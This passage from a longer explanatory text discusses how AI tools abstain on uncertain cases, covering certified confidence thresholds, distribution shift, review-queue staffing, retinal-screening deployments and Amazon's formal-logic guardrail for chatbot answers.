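Rabanser and Papernot compare each classifier with an ideal version that ranks all its right answers above all its wrong ones. If a classifier is right on a fraction *a* of all cases, the ideal version makes no errors until coverage exceeds *a*. Beyond that, it has to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy at coverage *c* is *a*/*c*.

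Suppose the bank's prototype would have got 100 of its 200 declined files right. Its overall accuracy would then be 86%, so with perfect ranking it could have answered 800 files without an error. It made 40, which leaves a gap of five percentage points. Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper limit on this gap:

gap ≤ unavoidable noise + limits of the model + ranking error + sampling error + training flaws and distribution shift

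Unavoidable noise arises when the input doesn't determine the answer, for instance when two competent underwriters would decide an identical file differently. The limits of the model account for mistakes that a more capable model would avoid. Ranking error comes from accepting the wrong files, and recalibration that preserves their order doesn't change it. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of test cases, so quadrupling them roughly halves it. The last term covers imperfect training and any difference between the test cases and later cases.

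The experiments support each part of this account. Larger networks came closer to the ideal, while results were further from it on images that human labellers disagreed about. The gap also widened when a cancer-detection model received images from a different hospital system. Developers can use the list mainly to decide where to spend money, since better labels won't fix a poor ranking, and ambiguous files stay ambiguous however well they are ranked. They can't use it to work out exactly how much each source contributes, because the terms may add up to more than the gap and one change can shrink several of them. Most of the evidence also comes from images and artificial data, and the analysis treats all errors as equally costly, although Maria's bank would not.

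### Certifying a threshold on held-out cases

The prototype's 5% error rate came from one sample of files, and another sample might have given 4% or 6%. A bank that has promised to keep errors below some limit needs to allow for this. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set out a method that works with any confidence score:

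1. The developer sets aside cases with known answers and fixes a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
2. For each threshold, the developer counts the answered cases n and the errors k, and calculates an upper confidence bound on the true error rate.
3. The developer picks the threshold with the highest coverage among those whose bound is within the target. If there is none, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

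An upper confidence bound is a deliberately pessimistic estimate. At 95% confidence, a developer who repeated the whole exercise with fresh samples would find the true rate above the bound at most 5% of the time. Dong and Shinnou offer two versions. The simpler one, named after Wassily Hoeffding, is

bound = k/n + √( ln(1/γ) / 2n )

where γ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For 40 errors in 800 answers and γ = 5%, this gives 5% + 4.3% = 9.3%. The Clopper–Pearson bound is more exact. It finds the error rate at which 40 or fewer errors in 800 would turn up only 5% of the time, which is about 6.5%. A tool that made exactly 5% errors in the test therefore can't get a certificate for 5%, though it could get one for 7%.

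That calculation assumes the bank tested a single threshold. If it tries 20 and keeps the most convenient, one may have passed by luck. To account for this, the proof divides the accepted chance of error among the candidates, so each gets 0.25%. The exact bound for 40 errors in 800 then rises to about 7.6%, so the bank can't certify even a 7% limit.

Dong and Shinnou did not apply this division in their own experiments. They tried every observed score as a threshold at the full γ and justified this as a form of fixed-sequence testing, in which a developer tests thresholds in a set order and normally stops at the first failure. Their published procedure instead continues after a failure and keeps the last threshold that passes. Their results therefore come from a less strict method than the one they prove correct.

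The experiments covered seven open models and two sets of questions, with 100 random splits into calibration and test halves. On the multiple-choice set, Qwen2.5-14B got 16.8% of all questions wrong. With a 5% error target and the exact bound, it answered 66% of the questions and got 4.4% of those wrong. Vicuna-7B, which got 41% of all questions wrong, never qualified for the 5% target.

Vicuna-13B qualified in only 14 of the 100 splits, and its average error rate in those was 5.5%, above the target. This doesn't by itself contradict the guarantee, because the guarantee counts "no threshold found" as a success. But when a weak tool rarely passes, a disproportionate share of its passes are due to luck. A bank should trust a certificate less if the vendor tried many versions of a tool before one passed.

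### The rule of three

The arithmetic is simplest when a test finds no errors at all. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. Finding no errors in 60 cases supports an upper limit of about 5% on the error rate, and finding none in 300 supports a limit of about 1%. The limit for Sohail and Haider's 25 error-free runs came from the exact form of the same equation.

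Only answered cases count towards n, so a tool that declines a fifth of its files needs 375 test files to produce 300 answers. Each error also increases the number of answers needed. To support a 5% limit, the bank needs 59 answers if none is wrong, 93 if one is wrong and 124 if two are.

### Why a certificate lapses

All of these bounds assume that future cases resemble the test cases. Dong and Shinnou's version requires that the calibration and later cases come from the same distribution and that the model and its sampling settings stay the same. A bank can break these conditions without noticing.

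A change in the mix of cases is enough to change the overall error rate, as with GPT-4o's two sets of reading questions. Suppose the tool's error rate is 3% for salaried applicants and 23% for people paid through apps. If the bank advertises to app workers and their share of the files the tool answers grows from 10% to 30%, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 9%. The tool still treats each type of file as it did before, so a test on the old files would not detect the increase.

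Replacing the model, even with a better version, breaks the other condition. When Zhang and colleagues trained their three models for accuracy, it rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every setting. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's own confidence signals often became much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A bank that kept its old threshold after such an upgrade would have a more accurate tool that was worse at flagging its wrong answers. Probes held up better because the researchers retrained them for each new version.

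Once a certificate lapses, the old test is no longer evidence of the current error rate, which may or may not have risen.

### What happened under distribution shift

Saeed and colleagues tested how well thresholds work when the cases change. They used two small Qwen models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, that choose from a list of options and give each a probability. They trained the models on news topics, film reviews, reading questions and school science, then set the thresholds using further questions from these tasks and, for some methods, from two others. They tested the thresholds on nine kinds of shifted data, including 77 types of banking request, tweets about finance, exam questions, and familiar questions with reworded or reordered options. With three training runs per model, this made 27 tests for each target error rate.

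Both models were less well calibrated on shifted data than on familiar data. After training and temperature scaling, the smaller model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points on familiar data and 8.7 points on shifted data. For the larger model, the average difference rose from 3.8 to 7.8 points.

With a target error rate of 10%, the main methods did as follows:

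| Method | Small model: coverage | Error rate | Tests over target | Large model: coverage | Error rate | Tests over target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top option | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Conformal prediction sets | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |
| Learned uncertainty score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
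| Full SHIFT-JEV | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 of 27 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 of 27 |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter threshold for all | 32.8% | 5.8% | 3 of 27 | 52.7% | 3.8% | 2 of 27 |

The learned uncertainty score also considers how far the top option leads the second and how many options there are, since 60% confidence means something different with 77 choices than with two. Adding these factors made a large difference for the small model. The full system adds more signals and can switch to a stricter threshold for unfamiliar inputs, but the switch had little effect. Conformal prediction sets list the options that could plausibly be right, and the tool answers only when the list has a single entry. They did badly here because they guarantee how often the list contains the right option, while the test measured errors among the answers given. Saeed and colleagues found the last method in the table while analysing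 their results, so it still needs a fresh test.

The average error rates are too low because a method that answers no questions on one kind of data is given an error rate of zero there. The number of tests in which a method's error rate exceeded the target is a better guide, although the 27 tests aren't independent because they reuse the same questions across training runs.

A vendor could truthfully advertise "no violations" for a tool that almost never answers. At a 5% target, the full system never exceeded the limit, but it answered only 0.0% of the shifted cases with the small model and 1.4% with the large one. It abstained so often because the calibration sets were too small to certify a rate that low, much as the rule of three would suggest.

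Confident errors were the hardest to catch. Exam questions look like the familiar science questions, and the larger model often got them wrong without any drop in confidence. Saeed and colleagues simulated streams of cases that changed halfway, with an alarm that triggered the stricter threshold. On exam questions, 84% of the larger model's streams still exceeded the 10% limit, compared with 100% under a fixed threshold. In another test, they removed the correct option, so every possible answer was wrong. The full system still answered about 60% of the time with either model.

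When the only change was in the share of cases for which each answer was right, alarms based on confidence or on the content of individual cases went off in at most 1% of streams. Counting how often the tool gave each answer caught 95% to 99% of the same changes, usually within about 40 cases. A bank could similarly monitor its weekly approval rate, though the false alarm rate in the study was 6% to 10%, above the intended 5%.

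Setting new thresholds with fresh data helped on some tasks. After further training, the researchers certified each new task on 160 held-out cases. The larger model answered 67% of cases with 3.5% errors on a set of customer requests, half of which were outside the listed options. But on finance tweets it answered only 7.3%, and 27% of those answers were wrong. The small model missed the target even on its original tasks, with 11.6% errors. These figures come from one training run, but they suggest that 160 cases are too few to rely on.

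### Learned abstention and thresholds compared

A threshold is applied outside the model, whereas Chandrasekaran's model learned during training when to answer "to be decided" (TBD). It is a small text classifier trained on roughly 419,000 examples, mostly pairs of sentences. The correct answer is YES if the first sentence supports the second, NO if it contradicts it, and TBD if it does neither. For example, "The manager approved one new project this quarter" doesn't establish that the manager approved all new projects, so the answer is TBD.

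On 44,597 test cases the model was right 82.6% of the time. The published error counts imply that it answered YES or NO on 30,527 cases, a coverage of 68%, and was wrong on 4,880 of them, a selective risk of 16%. In 2,872 of those errors, the correct answer was TBD.

Chandrasekaran compares this with a version that must always answer YES or NO, and the overall score (an average across the three labels, where 1 is perfect) falls from 0.83 to 0.49. That comparison proves little, because a model that can't answer TBD necessarily gets every TBD case wrong. A separately trained YES/NO model with a confidence threshold would have been a fairer comparison. Chandrasekaran did add a threshold to the three-way model, and withholding the least confident 10% of cases raised the score on the rest to 0.86, so the threshold was still useful alongside the learned label.

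Zhang and colleagues set up a more direct contest. They looked at methods that train a language model to say "I don't know", and asked whether the gains come from abstaining better or from answering better. Their accounting works like this:

errors left = errors before − (wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled) − wrong answers withheld

Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. Abstention training corrects 50 wrong answers, makes 10 right ones wrong, and teaches the model to withhold 200 answers, of which 160 are wrong. That leaves 300 − 40 − 160 = 100 errors in 800 answers, or 12.5%. If the original model used a plain threshold to withhold 200 answers, 160 of them also wrong, it would leave 140 errors in 800 answers, or 17.5%. The trained model's lower error rate comes entirely from its 40 extra right answers, not from better abstention.

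In TruthRL, a leading training method, the model receives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. When the trained model abstained, the original model had answered wrongly about 84% of the time. The figure for semantic entropy, which requires no training, was 85%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

The researchers then trained the same models purely for accuracy and added a threshold based on a probe. At the same coverage, this approach had an average error rate of 26.0%, against 26.9% for standard TruthRL. Two other abstention methods did worse, by eight and nine percentage points. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards, the threshold's lead averaged 1.5 points, but it came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B. TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models. The evidence supports the claim that a threshold can match trained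 abstention on factual questions, but is weaker for the claim that it does better.

An external threshold is easier to adjust than a model's learned tendency to abstain. If abstaining earns a reward of s, a model that maximises expected reward should answer when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + s)/2, which is Chow's rule in another form. Raising s from −0.5 to +0.5 should therefore move the model's internal threshold from 25% to 75%. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with both rewards and with the standard 0, and in eight of nine settings the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% under the three rewards. If half of the bank's underwriters fell ill and referrals became more expensive, the bank could lower an external threshold the same day, but it couldn't count on retraining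 to have the same effect.

Luo and colleagues propose a compromise in which the model learns to rank its answers by confidence, but the threshold for answering is set outside the model. During training, the model states its confidence with each answer. It receives a reward for a right answer and an equal penalty for a wrong one, and both are larger the higher that answer's confidence ranks within its batch. They report that this gives a better trade-off between coverage and errors than training for accuracy or calibration alone.

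The findings about TruthRL don't refute Chandrasekaran's design, because the two kinds of abstention respond to different problems. TBD means that the text lacks the evidence for a decision. Even a perfect model should answer TBD when Maria's photo cuts off the column with the senders' names. If the column is visible but the model misreads the sister's transfer, the file contains the answer and the doubt is about the model's reading. The factual questions in Zhang and colleagues' tests involve only this second kind of doubt. A bank could sensibly train its tool to recognise incomplete files and use an external threshold for doubt about the model's reading.

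## What happens after the system declines

After a tool abstains, someone still has to handle the case, and the right next step depends on why the tool abstained. If Maria's photo cuts off the senders' names, she can send a better one within minutes. If the tool can't determine whether the $600 is family help, an underwriter has to review it.

### Reasons for declining

| Reason | Example at the bank | Next step |
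|---|---|---|
| Forbidden request | A customer asks for another applicant's file | Refuse and keep a record of the attempt |
| Out of scope | A company applies through a tool tested only on personal loans | Pass the application to the business lending team |
| Missing evidence | The March statement isn't in the file | Ask the applicant for it |
| Low confidence | Every deposit is legible, but one might be family help | Send the file to an underwriter |
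| Unusable input | The photo is too blurry to read | Ask for a new photo and say what was wrong with the old one |
| Technical fault | The credit bureau's server is down | Try again later and keep the application open |

Only low confidence clearly calls for an expert's judgement. A bare "I cannot help" hides why the system declined. Maria might keep photographing her statement while the server is down, or wait for a decision when the only problem is a blurry picture. An underwriter who receives the file without a reason has to start from the beginning.

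Medical software can merge reasons in the same way. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of eight commercial systems that look for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. A "positive" result could mean signs of disease, a photograph that the software couldn't assess, or a technical failure. A human grader then had to find out which. The reason can matter medically because a patient whose retina is hidden by a cataract needs an examination in person.

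Under Zabolotnii's contract, the next step depends on which check failed. If the file is out of date, the software fetches it again. If a model isn't approved for the task, the software switches to another or stops. The contract also limits retries, and once they run out the software can only escalate, hold the case or stop. Without that limit, a tool that can't read the typeface on Maria's bank statement could keep asking her to send it again.

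A useful refusal can also show the next person where to look. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) proposes an "informed refusal" for cases in which several AI agents reason well but still disagree. It lists the disputed answers, the missing evidence and the question that would settle the matter. For Maria, the message might read: "Approve or reject; source of a regular $600 deposit unclear; who sends it?" An underwriter could resolve that with one phone call. The paper's experiments address other parts of the system, so they don't show whether such a message helps people make better decisions. If every agent makes the same mistake, there is no disagreement to trigger the message.

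A precise reason for declining can be wrong or unwise to disclose. The tool might report a problem with Maria's photo when it actually failed to read an unfamiliar layout. A precise reason could also help someone submitting forged statements evade the check that caught them. The bank can keep the full reason in its own record and show the applicant only what she needs to continue.

### The size of the queue

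A tool that handles 10,000 cases a day and declines 15% of them creates 1,500 reviews. At six minutes each, the work comes to

1,500 × 6 minutes = 9,000 minutes = 150 hours

or about nineteen people reviewing for eight hours a day. That leaves no time for training or difficult files. If cases arrive seven days a week and each reviewer works five, the lender needs 27 people.

Nineteen reviewers can finish 1,520 cases a day, only 20 more than the average load. After one day with 1,600 declined cases, 80 wait overnight, and the team needs four average days to clear them. A lender that staffs for the average load will therefore have a backlog much of the time.

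Raising the confidence threshold makes the queue longer:

| Share declined | Reviews a day | Reviewers needed | Minutes per case if the team stays at 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 13 | 9.1 |
| 15% | 1,500 | 19 | 6.1 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 25 | 4.6 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 38 | 3.0 |

If declines rise from 15% to 20% and the nineteen reviewers still take six minutes per case, the backlog grows by 480 cases a day. After ten working days, 4,800 cases are waiting, and a new applicant waits more than three days for a review.

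The extra reviews also find fewer mistakes per file, provided the confidence scores rank cases reasonably well, because the 500 additional files received fairly high scores. If the tool would have got 8% of them wrong, reviewers would catch at most 40 errors and spend at least 75 minutes per error caught. Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on the costs in Chow's rule.

Sorting the declined cases by reason can save more time than adjusting the threshold. If 600 of the 1,500 need only a new photo or another attempt to reach a server, software can handle them. The remaining 900 take 90 hours and need twelve reviewers.

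### Why reviewers approve by default

A reviewer with 4.6 minutes for a six-minute job has to save time somewhere. If the screen shows the tool's suggested answer, agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing means reading the file, writing down a reason and perhaps defending it to a manager. The reviewer also gets little warning that she is agreeing too often, because a bad loan may take years to fail.

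This can cancel the benefit of abstention. In the research prototype, the tool answered 800 of 1,000 files and got 40 of them wrong. Assume again that its preferred answer was wrong on half of the 200 files it declined. If underwriters decide 90% of those 200 correctly, as Chatrath and colleagues assumed of their reviewers, they make 20 errors and the bank has 60 in total. If they accept the tool's answer every time, they make 100 errors and the bank has 140, as many as if the tool had never abstained. If they review half the files properly and accept the tool's answer on the rest, the total is 100. The bank would report 80% coverage and 5% selective risk in all three cases, because neither figure includes the underwriters' decisions on declined files.

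Under Zabolotnii's contract, a review that misses its deadline must lead to a hold or a stop, and the software may never treat silence as approval. This addresses only part of the problem, because an approval still counts if the reviewer clicked it in a hurry.

Showing the reviewer a confidence figure could help her decide which files need more time, if the figure is informative. An overconfident tool would encourage her to skip files she should read. A bank could instead hide the tool's answer until the reviewer has entered her own. It could also add files with known wrong suggestions to the queue and count how many she corrects. Both measures take reviewing time, but the second lets the bank replace an assumed 90% with a rate measured on its own staff.

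A lender short of staff might use a second model to review the declined files. Chang and Geng tested an AI auditor that, without knowing the right answer, checked whether a model's steps supported its conclusion. They used 500 maths problems and added a confident but wrong hint to each. The hints cut Llama 3.3's accuracy from 96.2% to 90.2%, and the audit raised it to 96.6%. With GPT-3.5, a sternly worded audit made the model abandon more of its correct answers and did not improve accuracy. Both models are old, and the reasoning in a maths problem is easier to check than an underwriter's judgement about a deposit. The results suggest that a second model can correct some errors, but a lender would also have to count the correct answers that the review causes the first model to abandon.

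### Google's eye screening in Thailand

The best-known account of how refusals affect a workplace comes from rural and urban clinics in Thailand, where Google tested software for detecting diabetic retinopathy. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year.

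Before the trial, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that nurses usually emailed normal-looking images in batches and heard back within one or two weeks. MIT Technology Review reports waits of up to ten weeks. Google's software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

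The researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months, where they interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. They did this alongside a separate study of the software's accuracy. Their methods are well suited to finding out why a tool causes trouble, but can't show how many patients lost care as a result. The researchers worked for the company that made the tool, so their unflattering findings are somewhat more credible.

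The software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and, to protect its accuracy, designed it to reject images below a set standard. Nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. This rejection rate was probably foreseeable. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* found that 4,057 of 19,408 older photographs from Thailand's national programme (20.9%) were ungradable.

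Under the original rules, a patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for someone without a car or paid leave. The rules would also have given each of the country's 200 specialists 2,700 extra appointments a year if the country had met its screening target and a fifth of the patients screened had needed an appointment because of a poor photo.

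Nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures, and they were frustrated when the software rejected an image that looked healthy to them. Slow internet delayed the images that were good enough. One nurse said her clinic had got through only ten patients in its first two hours, though people had been waiting since six in the morning.

When it worked, the tool let nurses identify a positive result at once and refer the patient sooner, and one nurse screened 1,000 patients on her own. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede says the researchers changed the process for rejected images so that eye specialists reviewed them with the patient's medical records, and clinics no longer referred those patients automatically. This spared some patients a journey, but it returned work to the specialists whose time the software was meant to save.

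The accuracy study was more favourable. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine clinics. The software detected 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, while the specialists who reread every image as a safety check detected 84.8%. A human reviewer can therefore miss more cases than the software, and overruling the software doesn't always correct an error. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients for disease, poor eyesight or an ungradable image. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Retinal Physician, 2026), a review of the field, puts the share of images rejected in this study at 8% to 39%.

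### Later results from India and England

Five years later, the same Google system was still declining about a fifth of images. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examines its use at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023, after it had screened more than 600,000 patients. Eye specialists graded one image from each of 4,537 patients, sampled at random each quarter. The software judged 947 images (20.9%) ungradable for retinopathy and the specialists judged 596 (13.1%) ungradable, so the software declined at least 351 images that the specialists could read.

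The rejection rate shows no sign of the improvement that one might expect from years of use, though the figures don't measure a trend because the patients, cameras and clinics all differed from those in Thailand. Google employees also took part in this study. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set the quality standard high to protect diagnostic accuracy, and that a clinic could in principle choose a different one. On the images it accepted, the software detected 97.0% of severe cases.

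Specialists also disagree with one another about which images are usable. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* found that individual readers declared between 3% and 27% of images ungradable. Some of the gap between the software and the Indian study's specialists may come from different standards for what counts as gradable.

In India, the procedure after a bad photo had changed. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye. If none was usable, they gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and tried again. They referred the patient if the image was still ungradable.

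Rudnicka and colleagues compared eight systems on 202,886 screening visits in north-east London, England. Another 17 products, including Google's, were eligible but didn't take part. None of the researchers had a commercial interest in any of the systems, and the vendors never saw the human grades. Retinal Physician reports that the systems would have sent between 23% and 74% of visits to human graders. With 2.2 million people screened in England each year, that range would leave people with between about 500,000 and 1.6 million visits to grade, depending on the system. These totals include patients with signs of disease, so they aren't pure refusal rates, but they do show how much grading a hospital would have to staff. A hospital that compared only how well the systems detect severe disease would hardly see this difference, because all eight detected at least 95% of it.

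### Harm from delay and unequal refusals

A refusal can hurt the person who receives it, even if it looks cautious to the developer. Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial in young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those given a standard referral to an eye clinic. When software declines an image, the patient may have to go elsewhere for an examination, and many people referred this way never complete one.

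The burden can also fall unevenly. In India, the software declined images from 32.5% of patients over 60, against 14.9% of younger patients. The gap between men and women was smaller, at 22.2% against 19.5%. In London, the share of healthy eyes sent to human graders varied between population groups by 0.5 percentage points for one of the eight systems and by as much as 44 for another. All eight detected severe disease at largely similar rates across those groups. A health service that compared only detection rates would therefore have missed that some groups had to wait for a human grader more often than others.

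The same thing could happen at a bank. Its tool might decline to give an answer for 12% of salaried applicants and 36% of applicants paid through apps, and be wrong in 5% of the answers it does give for each group. An audit of error rates would find no difference between the groups, but applicants paid through apps would be three times as likely to wait for a decision.

A tool can decline to answer more often for some groups without treating them unfairly. The specialists in India also found more ungradable images among older patients, and Brant and colleagues suggest that clouded eyes and pupils that don't fully widen may be the cause. If the tool answered anyway, older patients would get quicker results, but it would probably miss more disease. An equal refusal rate is therefore a poor target by itself, though a large difference is a good reason to look for the cause.

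One remedy is to set separate thresholds. A bank could use one for payslips and another for app earnings, so that it doesn't hold every applicant to a standard chosen for the hardest documents. Each threshold needs its own test cases. By the rule of three, supporting a 5% limit on errors takes about 60 error-free answers for each type of document. The bank also has to decide whether to equalise waiting times or error rates. If app earnings are harder to read, a lower threshold shortens the wait for app workers but gives them more wrong decisions.

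Better inputs avoid that trade-off. MDedge reports a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. Some of the primary care pictures showed an eyelid or the curtains on the wall. Changing the threshold can't make those pictures useful, but training the photographers might prevent them. Maria's bank could check her photo while she still has the statement in her hand and tell her that a column is missing.

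The system also needs a safe default for unresolved cases, but choosing one is hard. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first screening images were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had it, and 28.4% again had ungradable images. Treating ungradable images as healthy could have missed disease in at least one person in ten, while sending everyone to a specialist would have meant referring a majority who turned out to have no retinopathy. Clinics can avoid much of both problems by repeating the photograph promptly and referring only people whose images are still unusable, as the Indian clinics did. For a loan, the bank could keep the application open, tell Maria when to expect an answer and make sure that no system records the delay as a rejection.

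All of these remedies leave some cases for human reviewers, who have to be paid. Automated screening in England could save £8 million to £10 million a year, according to Retinal Physician, and a health service could spend part of that on the cases the software declines. But money doesn't help where there are no specialists to hire. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, warn that even if software increases screening and more patients follow up on referrals, the health system may have no specialist care to offer them. A lender can usually hire underwriters, and before launch it can work out how many hours of their time it will need. If it can't staff the review queue, it can start with fewer applications.

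## Checking answers against formalised rules

Many cases in a review queue depend on written rules. If software could prove that an answer follows from those rules, fewer answers would need a reviewer. Amazon sells a guardrail that attempts this, called Automated Reasoning checks, to companies in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare. A guardrail is a program that inspects a model's answer before anyone relies on it. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service works and how it performed in tests. Twenty-nine of the paper's 30 authors work for Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business.

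The service uses language models to translate text into logical formulas and a solver to work out whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. Another program can check the solver's mathematics, but the translation is as fallible as anything else a language model writes.

### Translating and vetting the policy

A company uploads its policy once, and the service turns it into formal rules:

1. Software splits the document into passages. A language model picks out the statements that express a rule and writes each one as a formula with named variables. If a formula is malformed, the software returns it to the model with the error.
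2. Software combines the results. Two passages may use different names for the same thing, so it merges variables that are close in meaning.
3. The company's experts can then vet the rules. This step is optional.

For Maria's bank, one rule might define countable income as total deposits minus family help, and another might cap debt payments at 40% of countable income.

Experts can vet the rules with an automatic check for contradictory rules and unused variables. They can also read each rule in simple English, which the software produces from fixed templates so that no language model can distort it. They can write test questions with expected answers. The solver can generate further test cases and derive each result from the formal rules, so an unexpected result must come from the rules and not from a mistranslated question.

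### Translating the answer

When a chatbot answers a customer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into facts and a conclusion. The solver checks whether the translations are logically equivalent, since equivalent formulas can look different. If two models agree and the third reaches the opposite conclusion, the majority version has a confidence of 2/3, which is below the service's default requirement of 3/3.

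The solver then runs two searches. It looks for a situation in which the rules and the stated facts hold but the conclusion is false, and for one in which they hold and the conclusion is true. If it can find no situation of the first type, the conclusion follows from the rules. Each claim receives one of seven findings:

| Finding | Meaning | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long | An answer with hundreds of linked claims |
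| Translation ambiguous | The models translated it differently | "They don't count", where "they" could be deposits or debts |
| No translations | The rules have no variables for it | An answer about branch opening hours |
| Impossible | The stated facts contradict the rules | "Your countable income is higher than your total deposits" |
| Invalid | The conclusion must be false | "Your payments are 44% of countable income, so you are within the limit" |
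| Valid | The conclusion must be true | "Your payments are 44% of countable income, so you are over the limit" |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | "Your deposits are $4,200 and your payments $1,590, so you are within the limit" |

In the last example, Maria's payments are 38% of her deposits, but the answer doesn't include how much of those deposits is family help. The solver would return one scenario with no family help, where she is within the limit, and another with enough to put her over it. An underwriter would then know to ask how much of the money comes from family.

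### The park admission example

An and colleagues explain "satisfiable" using the pricing rules of an invented park. Regular admission is $50, and the low-season price is 75% of that. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the fee in credits, which come in batches of five. Each credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

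A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season. The chatbot replies, "No, $35.40 is not enough."

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Discount | −$15.00 (40%) | −$9.375 (25%) |
| Processing fee | +$10.00 | +$10.00 |
| Fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Paid in credits | $0 | $15.00 |
| Paid in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Cost of the credits | $0 | $9.00 |
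| Expense before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Tax | $3.25 | $3.2125 |
| Total | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits she is 35 cents short. With 15 credits she gets in with six cents to spare, because the $6 she saves by buying them outweighs the smaller discount. Ten credits would be too few, and 20 would exceed half the fee.

The chatbot's answer is therefore true in one situation the rules allow and false in another, so the finding is "satisfiable". A finding of "valid" would require the answer to be true in all of them. A visitor would probably call the answer wrong, because she can choose to buy credits. But in the formal rules, the number of credits is an unstated fact, and the solver doesn't assume she will make the best choice. Either way, the service doesn't approve the answer.

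An and colleagues asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, to judge the same answer, and both judged it valid. The models calculated $35.75 correctly but then dismissed the credits because the discount would be smaller. Both models are old, and newer ones may not make this mistake.

### Results on ConditionalQA-logic

The main test used 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 policy documents. The answer was valid in 377 of them. The researchers made most of the other 186 by altering right answers, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing the conclusion. They ran each case three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. No expert had vetted the formal rules.

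When the service required all three translations to agree, it produced these counts:

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Answer was valid | 169 | 962 |
| Answer was not valid | 10 | 548 |

An and colleagues report soundness and recall:

soundness = 1 − wrong approvals / all decisions = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

recall = right approvals / all valid answers = 169/1,131 = 14.9%

Of 1,689 decisions, 717 were correct, an accuracy of 42.4%. The service approved 179 answers, 10 of them (5.6%) wrongly. This error rate matters most to a customer who receives an approved answer.

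Soundness is the percentage of all decisions, including refusals, that are not wrong approvals, so a guardrail can raise it by approving less. A guardrail that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore also report recall. They chose soundness because companies that run chatbots wanted to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval, which is a reasonable question for an operator.

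Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, which in this test was a third of the time. If the chatbot were wrong only 1% of the time, a guardrail that approved every answer would reach 99% soundness.

The researchers also tested language models as judges. Each judge read the policy document and the answer, then decided whether the answer was valid. One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, could reason at length before deciding.

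| Method | Soundness | Recall | Approvals | Wrong | Share of approvals wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, 3 of 3 translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 179 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Amazon's service, 2 of 3 agree | 99.2% | 16.9% | 205 | 14 | 6.8% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 344 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three judge votes, all agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 396 | 30 | 7.6% |
| One judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 671 | 49 | 7.3% |
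| Approve nothing | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | – |

The judge with extended thinking approved almost four times as many valid answers as Amazon's service. Of its approvals, 7.3% were wrong, compared with 5.6% of the service's, but this difference could be due to chance because the service made only 179 approvals. The judge made more wrong approvals in total mainly because it approved more answers.

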